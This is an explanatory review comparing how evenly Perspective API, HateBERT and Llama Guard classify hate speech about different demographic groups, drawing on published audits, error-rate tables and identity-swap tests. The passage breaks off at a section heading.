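# How evenly Perspective API, HateBERT and Llama Guard classify speech about different demographic groups

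## The classifiers, their two kinds of error and how group differences are measured

Content moderation classifiers are programs that estimate whether a text is hateful, toxic or unsafe. Newspapers run them on reader comments, social media platforms on posts, and AI chatbot developers on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Much of what these operators want to catch is hate speech, which attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. The demographic group that hate speech is about or aimed at is called its target group. A classifier that works well on average can still work badly for one target group. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found unequal accuracy across seven target groups in every system they tested, including Perspective API, HateBERT and Llama Guard. These three systems differ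 in age, design and purpose. A classifier can fail a group by missing hate against it, which leaves its members unprotected, or by flagging harmless text that mentions it, which can silence its members and the people who defend them.

An operator sends a text to the classifier and gets back one or more scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services, stress that the operator still has to choose a threshold, above which a text is flagged, and decide what to do with flagged texts. The operator may delete the text, put it behind an age barrier, hold it temporarily or add a warning label. Some operators act on the score automatically, while others send texts near the threshold to a human moderator. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the commenting software Talk used a Perspective toxicity score of 0.8 as its default threshold.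 A commenter whose text scored higher got a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version still scored above 0.8, the software held it for a moderator.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service. Its main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Separate scores cover severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Each score runs from 0 to 1. A single model produces the scores for many languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes this model as "token-free", meaning that it works on characters rather than a fixed list of words or word pieces.

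*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalises Perspective's scores against a collection that is half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.9 measures neither how severe a comment is nor what share of readers would object to it. The paper also found that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas Jigsaw's instructions let annotators apply the training label when either condition held. Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, since a comment can be very rude without attacking anyone's religion or race. Jin and colleagues therefore used the identity attack score, which is closer to hate speech, and results for the two scores are not interchangeable.

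Results from different years are not comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Two studies of "Perspective" may therefore have measured two different models. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Besides its use in comment sections, Perspective has been researchers' standard tool for measuring toxicity, and AI developers have used it to filter training text. From January nobody will be able to rerun an experiment on it, though Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

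### HateBERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in words hidden from ordinary sentences. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (*HateBERT*, 2021) made HateBERT by continuing this training of the English BERT on about 1.5 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. For a sentence beginning "Women are", BERT's most probable next word was "excluded". After the additional training, HateBERT's three most probable words were all insults to women's intelligence.

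HateBERT becomes a classifier only in a second step, fine-tuning, when it is trained on examples labelled as hateful or harmless. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned it on three collections of tweets in turn. OffensEval has 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language, which includes plain swearing. AbusEval has the same tweets labelled for abuse, a narrower category. HatEval has 13,000 tweets labelled for hate against migrants and women. Everything else in it, including abuse of any other group, is a negative example.

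HateBERT has several versions, which behave differently. The version fine-tuned on HatEval caught only 18% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval. The version fine-tuned on OffensEval caught 77% of the hateful tweets in HatEval, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged there were hateful. Jin and colleagues used the OffensEval version, which was trained to detect bad language in general rather than hate against groups. Caselli and colleagues also acknowledge that the Reddit comments are biased toward one large community devoted to insulting fat people.

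HateBERT remains in use. Caselli and colleagues offer it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which counted 8,140 downloads in one month in mid-2026. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) still count it among the strong baselines for short toxic texts, although they say the field has largely moved on to guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts, replies or posts as safe or unsafe.

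### Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard was an early and influential guard model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticized the use of tools such as Perspective to protect a chatbot, mainly because those tools enforce one fixed policy and treat a user's question and an AI system's answer as the same kind of text. Llama Guard takes the policy as part of its input. The operator provides a numbered list of harm categories and the conversation, and states whether the model should assess the user or the chatbot. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The operator can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word as a numerical score.

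Inan and colleagues built the first version of Llama Guard from Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house testers. They kept a quarter of the set for evaluation. To teach the model to apply only the categories listed in its prompt, they sometimes deleted the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore use the model to detect only hate speech by supplying the hate category alone, as Jin and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3.

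The wording of that category affects what counts as an error. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the hate category covers content that is hateful toward people because of characteristics such as race, disability, caste or gender identity, as well as content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Under this policy, even a politely phrased negative stereotype is a violation. A rude remark that mentions no group is not a violation, although Perspective should give it a high toxicity score.

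Meta lists two text-only versions of Llama Guard 3, with one and eight billion parameters, and a larger one that also handles images. Jin and colleagues tested the two text-only models. The current version is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and assesses text and images together. It was released on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, and Meta's page for a companion product, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still listed it in the menu in August 2026. Results for Llama Guard 3 may not hold for Llama Guard 4.

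### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A classifier can flag a harmless text, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Four ratios follow from counting these mistakes:

- False positive rate = flagged harmless texts ÷ all harmless texts. A high rate means over-moderation.
- False negative rate = missed harmful texts ÷ all harmful texts. A high rate means under-moderation.
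- Recall = caught harmful texts ÷ all harmful texts, or one minus the false negative rate.
- Precision = caught harmful texts ÷ all flagged texts.

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low. On English text, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%, according to Meta's in-house figures, republished by NVIDIA. Overall figures like these can hide large differences between groups.

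Precision depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, it flags 800 harmful texts and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 94%. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is harmful, 10,000 comments include 100 harmful ones. The same classifier flags 80 of those and 495 harmless comments, so its precision falls to 14%. Hartmann and colleagues balanced their test sets between hateful and harmless texts, both overall and for each group. This makes groups easier to compare, but precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision on a real platform.

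All these ratios also depend on the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. To judge a classifier independently of any one threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one.

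A classifier can do well at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones and still miss most of the hate. On ToxiGen, a test set of machine-generated hate, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 82.9% for Perspective, the second-best result among the five services. Yet at the threshold they applied, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Much of the problem was the threshold, since a lower one would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless texts.

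The same thing can happen to one group and not to another. For example, an invented classifier scores five hateful and five harmless texts about each of two groups, A and B. It ranks the hateful and harmless texts in the same order for both groups, but every score for B is 0.2 lower than the corresponding score for A.

| | Scores of hateful texts | Scores of harmless texts | Recall at 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 | AUC within the group |
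|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 100% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Group B | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 | 60% | 0% | 0.96 |

Within each group there are 25 ways to pair a hateful text with a harmless one, and the hateful text scores higher in 24 of them, which gives the AUC of 0.96. By that measure the classifier treats the groups alike. At a threshold of 0.5, though, it misses two of the five hateful texts about B and none about A, and it wrongly flags one harmless text about A and none about B. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.3 for texts about B, the two groups would have identical error rates. Changing the threshold does not help when the classifier ranks one group's texts badly. A gap in recall at a single threshold can therefore come from a threshold that does not suit one group or from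 poor ranking, and readers cannot tell which if a paper reports only recall or F1.

Pinned AUC is meant to capture differences between groups that the AUC within each group misses. The researcher builds a new test set for each group, half of it made up of texts about that group and half drawn at random from the whole collection, and computes the AUC on the mixture. The result therefore also depends on how hateful texts about the group score against harmless texts about other groups. In the invented example, hateful texts about B sometimes score below harmless texts about A, and pinned AUC is about 0.945 for both groups, compared with 0.96 within each group. The lower figure shows that the scores are misaligned but not which group's hateful texts the classifier misses, so pinned AUC has to be read alongside the two error rates. Hartmann and colleagues preferred it to the alternatives for comparing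 groups, though they note that its inventors later acknowledged its limitations.

Adjusting the threshold is also more useful for some systems than for others. Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a modest shift in the threshold changes few classifications.

Every measure that compares groups on labelled texts assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. If a collection contains more borderline cases about Muslims than about women, an even-handed classifier will look biased. Identity-swap tests avoid this problem by changing only the identity term, the word or phrase that names the group. "I hate immigrants" and "I hate trans people" should get the same score, and any difference comes from the identity term. The drawback is that most of the test sentences are short and artificial.

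### Target group and author

The author of a text may not belong to the group it is about. A white user can post about Black people, and a Black user can post about football in African American English, the dialect of many Black Americans. A classifier could treat every target group evenly and still flag one dialect too often, or treat dialects evenly and flag text about one group too often. Research around 2019 and 2020 dealt largely with dialect, and Jin and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers were much more likely to label African American English as offensive. In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020), the researchers ran BERT-based classifiers on tweets in African American and Standard American English and tried to reduce the racial bias the models had learned in training.

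Sometimes a text's author belongs to the group the text targets, especially with reclaimed slurs, where members of a group use a derogatory word among themselves. Perspective scores each text without information about its author, so it has no direct way to tell this use from an attack.

### The test sets

Two of the six collections that supply most of the evidence are diagnostic tests, with a separate batch of examples for each known difficulty. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck in 2021 after interviewing staff of non-governmental organisations about the problems they met tackling online hate. It covers 29 difficulties, including both kinds of hate and harmless texts that resemble hate, such as denouncements of it. Many of its sentences come from templates, so "X are disgusting" appears once for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims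 and immigrants. Five annotators checked every example. The design suits identity-swap tests very well, but the sentences are simple and repetitive.

GPT-HateCheck keeps the seven groups and 24 of the difficulties, leaving out those that concern odd spellings. It replaces the templates with new examples written by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. These texts are more varied and more natural, and there are between 606 and 741 per group. However, they are no longer strictly parallel across groups, since the hateful texts about Muslims differ from those about women in much more than the identity term.

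The other four are larger collections that Hartmann and colleagues used in their audit. Civil Comments contains human-written comments that average 48 words, which is long for the field. HateXplain's texts are also human-written but shorter. At least three annotators labelled each one, recorded the target group and marked the words that led to their judgement. The hate in both datasets is mainly explicit.

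ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open insults and often relies on a stereotype. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race. SBIC contains real posts, but a language model generated much of ToxiGen, so Hartmann and colleagues advise caution with ToxiGen results. In their audit, false alarms were more common on the explicit collections, and misses were more common on the implicit ones. A comparison of two groups can therefore depend on which collection a researcher picks, even with the same classifier and threshold.

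### Warmth and competence

Analyzing implicit hate requires a systematic way to describe stereotypes. Most researchers who have tried this for hate speech use the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It places the stereotype of a group on two dimensions. Warmth is whether people see the group's intentions as friendly and trustworthy, and competence is whether they see the group as able to act on those intentions.

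Many groups are rated differently on warmth and competence. In Fiske's American surveys, respondents believed that society sees middle-class people as both warm and competent. They believed it sees elderly people as warm but not very competent, which tends to go with pity, and rich people as competent but cold, which goes with envy. Welfare recipients were rated low on both, which goes with contempt. These ratings describe perceived social attitudes and aren't evidence of what the groups are like.

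Jin and colleagues applied the model to messages instead of groups. They used a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another to score each text in GPT-HateCheck for warmth and competence. The valence of these scores is their direction, favourable or unfavourable. Their distance from neutral is how far they lie from zero in either direction, so a strong compliment and a strong insult may have the same distance but opposite valence.

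A message's position can also differ from that of the group it mentions. Someone may call elderly people selfish, although the prevailing stereotype is that they are warm, or describe immigrants so blandly that the message is close to neutral. Jin and colleagues report that classifiers do worst on messages where the stereotype is mild. This finding doesn't show whether groups with mild stereotypes also get worse treatment, which would require a comparison across groups.

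## Accuracy by target group on labelled test sets

A researcher can test whether a classifier treats target groups evenly by running it on labelled texts and counting its mistakes on texts about each group. Jin and colleagues did this for Perspective API, HateBERT and Llama Guard on the same messages. Other studies compared Perspective with other commercial services, or Llama Guard with general language models. All of these studies found gaps between groups, some very large. They disagree about which groups fare worst, especially about women, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

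### The three systems on one set of messages

The messages come from GPT-HateCheck, a test set written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jin and colleagues left out examples that target no protected group, such as abuse of objects, and kept about 4,600 messages about seven groups. They preferred these messages to real posts because real posts about different groups often come from different forums or keyword searches, so a gap in accuracy could come from the source of the posts instead of the group.

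A message counted as flagged if Perspective's identity attack score, or the probability that Llama Guard 3 gave to "unsafe" under its hate category, was above 0.5. The table shows recall for each group, with precision in brackets.

| Target group | Perspective | HateBERT | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% (98%) | 59% (77%) | 79% (99%) | 83% (100%) |
| Trans people | 85% (99%) | 78% (86%) | 83% (97%) | 95% (100%) |
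| Gay people | 95% (90%) | 87% (87%) | 97% (93%) | 99% (99%) |
| Black people | 97% (84%) | 86% (79%) | 94% (88%) | 98% (88%) |
| Disabled people | 55% (98%) | 61% (82%) | 76% (97%) | 93% (99%) |
| Muslims | 95% (96%) | 85% (84%) | 95% (91%) | 99% (100%) |
| Immigrants | 58% (99%) | 76% (86%) | 81% (99%) | 79% (100%) |
| Average | 78% (95%) | 76% (83%) | 86% (95%) | 92% (98%) |

Perspective has the widest gaps between groups. It missed 45 of every 100 hateful messages about disabled people, 42 about immigrants and 38 about women, but only 3 about Black people. The other classifiers have smaller gaps between much the same groups. All four were best at catching hate against gay people, Black people and Muslims, and women were among the three groups with the lowest recall for every classifier.

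The larger Llama Guard is better on average, but the gap between its best and worst groups is almost as wide as the smaller model's, at 20 points compared with 21. Its largest gain was in recall for abuse of disabled people, which rose from 76% to 93%. Recall for abuse of immigrants fell slightly, from 81% to 79%, and the larger model missed abuse of immigrants more often than abuse of any other group.

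Chance cannot explain the big differences. With roughly 400 hateful messages per group, a recall of 62% has a margin of error of about five points, but the four-point gap between women and immigrants in the larger Llama Guard could easily be noise. The real uncertainty is greater than this margin because GPT-3.5 Turbo's messages repeat phrases. The phrase "a burden" carried the stereotype in 26 of the messages about disabled people, so a classifier that fails on that phrase could lose about six points of recall for the group.

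Jin and colleagues do not report false positive rates by group, but their other figures allow an estimate. For women, Perspective's recall of 62%, precision of 98% and accuracy of 73.1% imply that about 415 of the 606 messages are hateful and that Perspective wrongly flagged about 5 of the 191 harmless ones, or 3%. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 24% for Black people, 22% for gay people, 10% for Muslims, and 3% or less for the other groups.

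Perspective misses a lot of hate against women, disabled people and immigrants, but seldom flags harmless text about them. It catches nearly all the hate against Black people and gay people, but also flags more than a fifth of the harmless messages that mention them. On a forum that deletes flagged comments automatically, the first three groups would see more abuse, and conversations about the other two would lose more harmless comments.

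HateBERT is an exception to this pattern, since by the same estimate it flagged about 38% of the harmless messages about women and missed 41% of the hateful ones. Uniformly low scores for text about women would produce misses but not false alarms, so HateBERT must also be bad at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. This is less surprising given that it was trained on OffensEval, whose labels mark offensive language of any kind.

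The larger Llama Guard comes closest to equal false alarm rates across groups, except for messages about Black people. It flagged about 17% of the harmless messages about Black people and roughly 2% or less of those about every other group.

Precision for messages about Black people was 84% in Perspective and 88% in both versions of Llama Guard, the lowest of the seven groups in each case. Because such different systems share this weakness, the test set may be part of the cause. Its harmless messages about Black people could be harder to classify than those about other groups, or some could be mislabelled.

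Accuracy also depends on which Perspective score is used, more for some groups than for others. Jin and colleagues repeated the test using the toxicity score instead of the identity attack score and got lower accuracy for every group. The identity attack score was about 13 percentage points more accurate for Black people, immigrants and trans people and 8 or 9 points more accurate for women, but only one point more accurate for disabled people. It still did badly on some groups. Its accuracy on messages about immigrants was 68.9%, which is lower than flagging every message would have achieved, because about 73% of them are hateful.

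The same test included a fifth classifier, ToxDect-roberta, a research model for detecting toxicity whose developers tried to reduce its reliance on swear words, identity terms and dialect. It still performed unevenly, catching 97% of the hate against Muslims and 96% against Black people, but 25% against women and 23% against disabled people. Jin and colleagues suspect that its training data contained few examples about the groups with low detection rates, but they could not check because the data's creators did not publish how often each group appears.

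### Five commercial services

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues is much larger. They sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. The first of the audit's three experiments measures accuracy. They ran it in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results.

Their samples contained about 50,000 texts from Civil Comments, 33,000 from SBIC, 14,000 from HateXplain and 7,800 from ToxiGen. The services return different sets of scores, from four for Microsoft to sixteen for Google, so for each dataset they picked the scores that best matched its labels and used the highest of them. A text could count as hateful because of a high insult score even if its identity attack score was low.

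Perspective's errors changed direction from one collection to the next:

| Collection | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, in line with the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, but between 70% and 83% on the other three collections. The Civil Comments result deserves some suspicion because Jigsaw published that collection, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that overlap between training and test data can inflate such figures.

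The figures for individual groups are pinned AUC, which is calculated on a mix of texts about one group and texts from the whole collection. The next table gives Perspective's figures and, after the slash, the simple average of all five services. There are no group figures for SBIC, and none for disabled or Latinx people on HateXplain.

| Target group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
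| Asian people | 91% / 81% | 76% / 79% | 85% / 78% |
| Black people | 87% / 74% | 77% / 77% | 75% / 72% |
| Disabled people | 95% / 77% | – | 82% / 73% |
| Women | 94% / 80% | 89% / 81% | 90% / 81% |
| Jewish people | 93% / 77% | 90% / 75% | 81% / 71% |
| Latinx people | 98% / 83% | – | 72% / 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 86% / 73% | 89% / 86% | 73% / 67% |
| Muslims | 89% / 74% | 90% / 78% | 86% / 71% |

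A group's rank depends heavily on the collection. Perspective did best on texts about Latinx people in Civil Comments and worst on them in ToxiGen. The average for LGBTQIA+ people is the lowest on both of those collections and the highest on HateXplain. Some of the samples are small, with only 130 Civil Comments texts about Latinx people and 202 ToxiGen texts about women. The HateXplain figures are harder to judge, because the paper gives that sample as 14,000 texts in one place, 50,000 in another and 1,748 in a third.

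Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services were most accurate on women, followed by Black people. Their figures support the claim about women better than the claim about Black people. Women have the highest average on ToxiGen, the second highest on HateXplain and the third highest on Civil Comments, while Black people never rank above fourth. However, OpenAI's service had its lowest ToxiGen figure for women, at 82%, and its highest for disabled people, at 93%.

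Perspective API lowers several of the averages. Its figures for disabled people were 45% on Civil Comments and 41% on ToxiGen, and its figure for Jewish people on HateXplain was 31%. A value below 50% means it tended to give harmless texts higher scores than hateful ones. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

The paper describes some false positive and false negative rates by group but has no full table of them. The services tended to flag too much harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most of them missed a large share of the hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service in particular missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. The results for Black and disabled people match what Jin and colleagues found for Perspective.

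### The disagreement about women

Speech about women is among the most accurately classified in one study and among the least accurately classified in the other. The two results for Perspective, the only system tested in both studies, are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Both studies have separate results for women, disabled people, Muslims and Black people. In Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC was highest for disabled people, followed by women, Muslims and Black people. In GPT-HateCheck, its recall was in the reverse order, highest for Black people and lowest for disabled people. But its precision there was consistent with the AUC order, at 98% for women and disabled people, 96% for Muslims and 84% for Black people. This is probably because Perspective gives fairly low scores to text about women and disabled people, whether hateful or harmless, and higher scores to text about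 Black people.

Low scores reduce recall much more than AUC, as with group B in the earlier invented example. A harmless message about Black people that scores 0.6 lowers AUC because it ranks above many hateful messages, but it does not affect recall.

The threshold therefore accounts for much of the conflict. Jin and colleagues corrected the scores for each group's average bias, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Perspective's recall for women then rose from 62% to 78%, while its precision fell only from 98% to 95%. Perspective could evidently separate many of the messages it had missed from harmless ones, but the common threshold was too high for them.

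The choice of score explains less. Perspective's accuracy on women was 73.1% with its identity attack score and 64.6% with its toxicity score, and women ranked near the bottom with both. Hartmann and colleagues took the highest of several scores, which can catch a sexist insult that a single score would miss. Neither study tried this on GPT-HateCheck, so its effect on recall for hate speech about women is unknown.

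Differences between the collections probably matter too. The Civil Comments texts about women average 72 words, which gives a classifier more context than a one-sentence message, and Perspective may have been trained on similar comments. But these differences cannot fully explain the results. ToxiGen's texts are short, largely machine-written and mostly free of slurs, much like the harder messages in GPT-HateCheck, yet Perspective's best figure on ToxiGen was still for women.

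A direct test would compute recall by group on ToxiGen or AUC by group on GPT-HateCheck, but neither paper reports these figures. The public archive of Perspective scores from 2026 could allow such a test even after the service closes, if the archive covers texts with labelled target groups. HateBERT hardly needs the test, because it produced many false positives and many false negatives on text about women, and no threshold would remove both.

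### How often services flag each group

Some fairness studies ignore the labels and compare only how often a classifier flags comments about each group. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) did this for Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, and services from Google and Clarifai. It used comments from a Jigsaw collection, each about a single group, and compared the flag rate for a majority group with the rate for all the others combined: men with other genders, white people with other ethnicities, and heterosexual people with other orientations. For Perspective, a comment counted as unsafe if any of six scores reached 0.5.

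The study's main measure, demographic parity difference, is the absolute difference between the shares of comments flagged for the two groups being compared. It was largest for sexual orientation in all four services. OpenAI's service had the widest gaps overall, with differences of 13 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7 for gender and 5 for ethnicity. Some gaps were wider among comments about two characteristics. The difference by ethnicity doubled to 10 points when a comment also concerned gender.

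These rates include correct flags as well as errors. If half of the comments about gay people in a collection were toxic, compared with a third of those about straight people, a perfect classifier would show a gap of 17 points, and a classifier that flagged everything would show none. Achara and Chhabra partly allow for this with a second measure, which covers only comments that a language model rates as negative toward the group. But a negative comment need not be toxic, so the second measure also mixes errors with correct flags.

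Equal flagging rates can be misleading. Of the four services, Google's had the smallest gaps between groups, partly because it flagged so many comments about every group. It flagged the largest share of comments, and in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments.

For disability, Achara and Chhabra took physical disability as the majority group and compared it with intellectual, psychiatric and other disabilities. Their result therefore cannot show whether the classifiers treat text about disabled people worse than text about anyone else.

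Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the minimum recommended for Perspective, narrowed Perspective's gaps and widened Google's. Perspective missed 45% of the hate against disabled people at 0.5 and would have missed at least as much at 0.7. An operator who looked only at flagging rates could still count the narrower gaps as an improvement in fairness.

### Llama Guard and the naming of target groups

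In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the category codes in Llama Guard 3-8B's output to test whether the model could recognise the kind of group under attack. They replaced its usual policy with nine categories: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, social class and physical appearance. The model had to decide whether a text was biased and, if so, against which of these. The texts came from twelve existing datasets with 46,781 texts in total, about 70% of them biased.

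Given only the written policy, Llama Guard missed 44% of the biased texts and flagged 18% of the unbiased ones. Its miss rate was 51 percentage points higher for its worst category than for its best. A biased text also counts as missed if the model names the wrong category, so a racist text flagged as religious bias would count as a miss for race.

Majumdar and colleagues then added ten worked examples to each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the text being tested. The overall miss rate fell to 36%, but the gap between the best and worst categories grew to 76 percentage points, apparently because the examples helped some categories far more than others. Llama Guard also did poorly on texts that target two characteristics. With the examples, its miss rate for texts about both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 80 percentage points from its rate for texts about just one of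 them.

Part of this gap comes from the kind of bias in each dataset. With ten examples, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 90% on HateXplain and 84% on ToxiGen, the latter being the best among the models in the detailed comparison. Its F1 was below 1% on three datasets of sentences that link a gender to a job. These sentences contain no abuse, so a model built to detect unsafe content may reasonably not flag them. Since they all fall under gender, they raise the miss rate for that category but are not evidence that Llama Guard overlooks hatred of women.

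Majumdar and colleagues also trained several smaller models on part of the same data. The one with the highest F1 for detecting bias, a version of the language model DeBERTa, missed 5% of the biased texts, flagged 23% of the unbiased ones and had a gap of 21 points between categories. Although it had the advantage of being trained on the datasets that supplied the test, the result suggests that a wide gap between groups is not inherent in the task.

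More recent work on guard models has focused on overall reliability. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models on balanced samples of about 200 items from each of six safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3-8B missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose language model in the study. Hu gives no results by group or dialect. Other researchers could calculate these from the public release, which includes every model's decision on every item, but only 200 of the items come from the one benchmark devoted to statements about groups.

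None of these studies tested Llama Guard 4. Meta reports the model's recall on English text but does not break it down by group.

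## Tests that change only the group named

The gaps between groups on GPT-HateCheck may come partly from the texts, which differ in much more than the group they name. Perspective missed 45% of the hate against disabled people in this test set, but the results cannot show whether its scores were low because of the words "disabled people" or because of phrases such as "a burden".

An identity-swap test can separate these causes because only the identity term changes between versions of a sentence. Comparing the versions' scores also requires no labels. If one version scores 0.4 and another 0.7, the classifier treats the groups differently, whatever the correct label is.

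Keeping the rest of the sentence the same can make a large difference to the measured gap between groups. Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) ran the language model GLM-5.3-Flash on all of HateCheck, and it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On harmless sentences that exist in the same form for all seven groups, its error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. Most of the false alarms on the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

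A swap test measures only how a classifier responds to the name of a group. If a classifier misses hate against disabled people because it does not recognise the stereotypes used against them, swapping identity terms in generic insults will not reveal the problem. Ordinary test sets are therefore still needed alongside swap tests.

The method goes back to a problem that Jigsaw's researchers found in their own early toxicity classifiers, which were trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, report that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got unreasonably high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifiers had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. To measure the effect, the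 researchers listed 51 identity terms and put such terms into templates like "I hate all [identity]" and "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, on which to compare error rates between terms.

### Which identity terms raise or lower the score

Jin and colleagues applied the method to HateCheck. They kept only templates with exactly one sentence for each of the seven groups, and they dropped templates with slurs, because one group's slur may be more hateful than another's. That left 333 templates and 2,331 sentences. They then measured how far each identity term shifts a classifier's score:

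1. Run the classifier on all seven versions of a template.
2. Subtract the median of the seven scores from each score.
3. For each group, average the results over the 333 templates.

Suppose the seven versions of a template score between 0.55, for women, and 0.82, for Black people, with a median of 0.70. Subtracting the median gives −0.15 for women and +0.12 for Black people, and these differences go into each group's average. "I love [identity]" should score far below "I hate [identity]", but subtracting each template's own median removes that gap and leaves only the differences between groups.

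All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The classifiers shared this pattern despite having very different designs and training data.

Perspective tends to give higher scores to sentences about trans people and lower scores to sentences about immigrants, while HateBERT does the reverse. Jin and colleagues published the individual shifts only as a chart, but their attempt to correct for the shifts reveals these directions. Subtracting a group's average shift from its scores lowers recall if the shift is positive and raises it if the shift is negative. With this correction, Perspective's recall fell for trans people and rose for immigrants, and HateBERT's did the opposite.

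The largest shift, an average of +33.9 percentage points for Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, the model whose developers had set out to reduce bias. Nearly all of its scores lie close to 0 or 1, so it must have scored the sentence about Black people near 1 and the median version near 0 on roughly a third of the templates or more, rather than scoring every sentence slightly higher.

The shifts help explain Perspective's uneven accuracy on GPT-HateCheck, where it caught more hate but also raised more false alarms for Black people and gay people than for women and disabled people. The swap test indicates that this pattern comes at least partly from the identity terms themselves, rather than entirely from other differences between the texts.

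HateBERT gave lower scores to sentences about women in the swap test, but by the earlier estimate it flagged about 38% of the harmless messages about women in GPT-HateCheck. Something in those messages other than the word "women" must have caused the false alarms.

Jin and colleagues found a similarly puzzling result for Llama Guard 3. The larger version reacted less to identity terms than the smaller one, but the gap between its best and worst groups on GPT-HateCheck was almost as wide. The remaining gap may come from the content of the messages, such as stereotypes that the model does not recognise. Alternatively, HateCheck's blunt sentences may be too easy for the larger model. If it scores "I hate [identity]" near 1 for every group, the test will find no shift, even if the identity term still affects its scores in less obvious cases.

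Earlier tests of Perspective gave more reassuring results. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the original HateCheck study found that Perspective sometimes over-moderated particular groups but had no systematic bias against any of them. That study counted correct and incorrect classifications, whereas Jin and colleagues compared scores. At a threshold of 0.5, a hateful sentence that scores 0.95 when it names one group and 0.65 when it names another counts as correct both times. Jigsaw may also have retrained the model between the two studies.

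### Comparisons with majority groups

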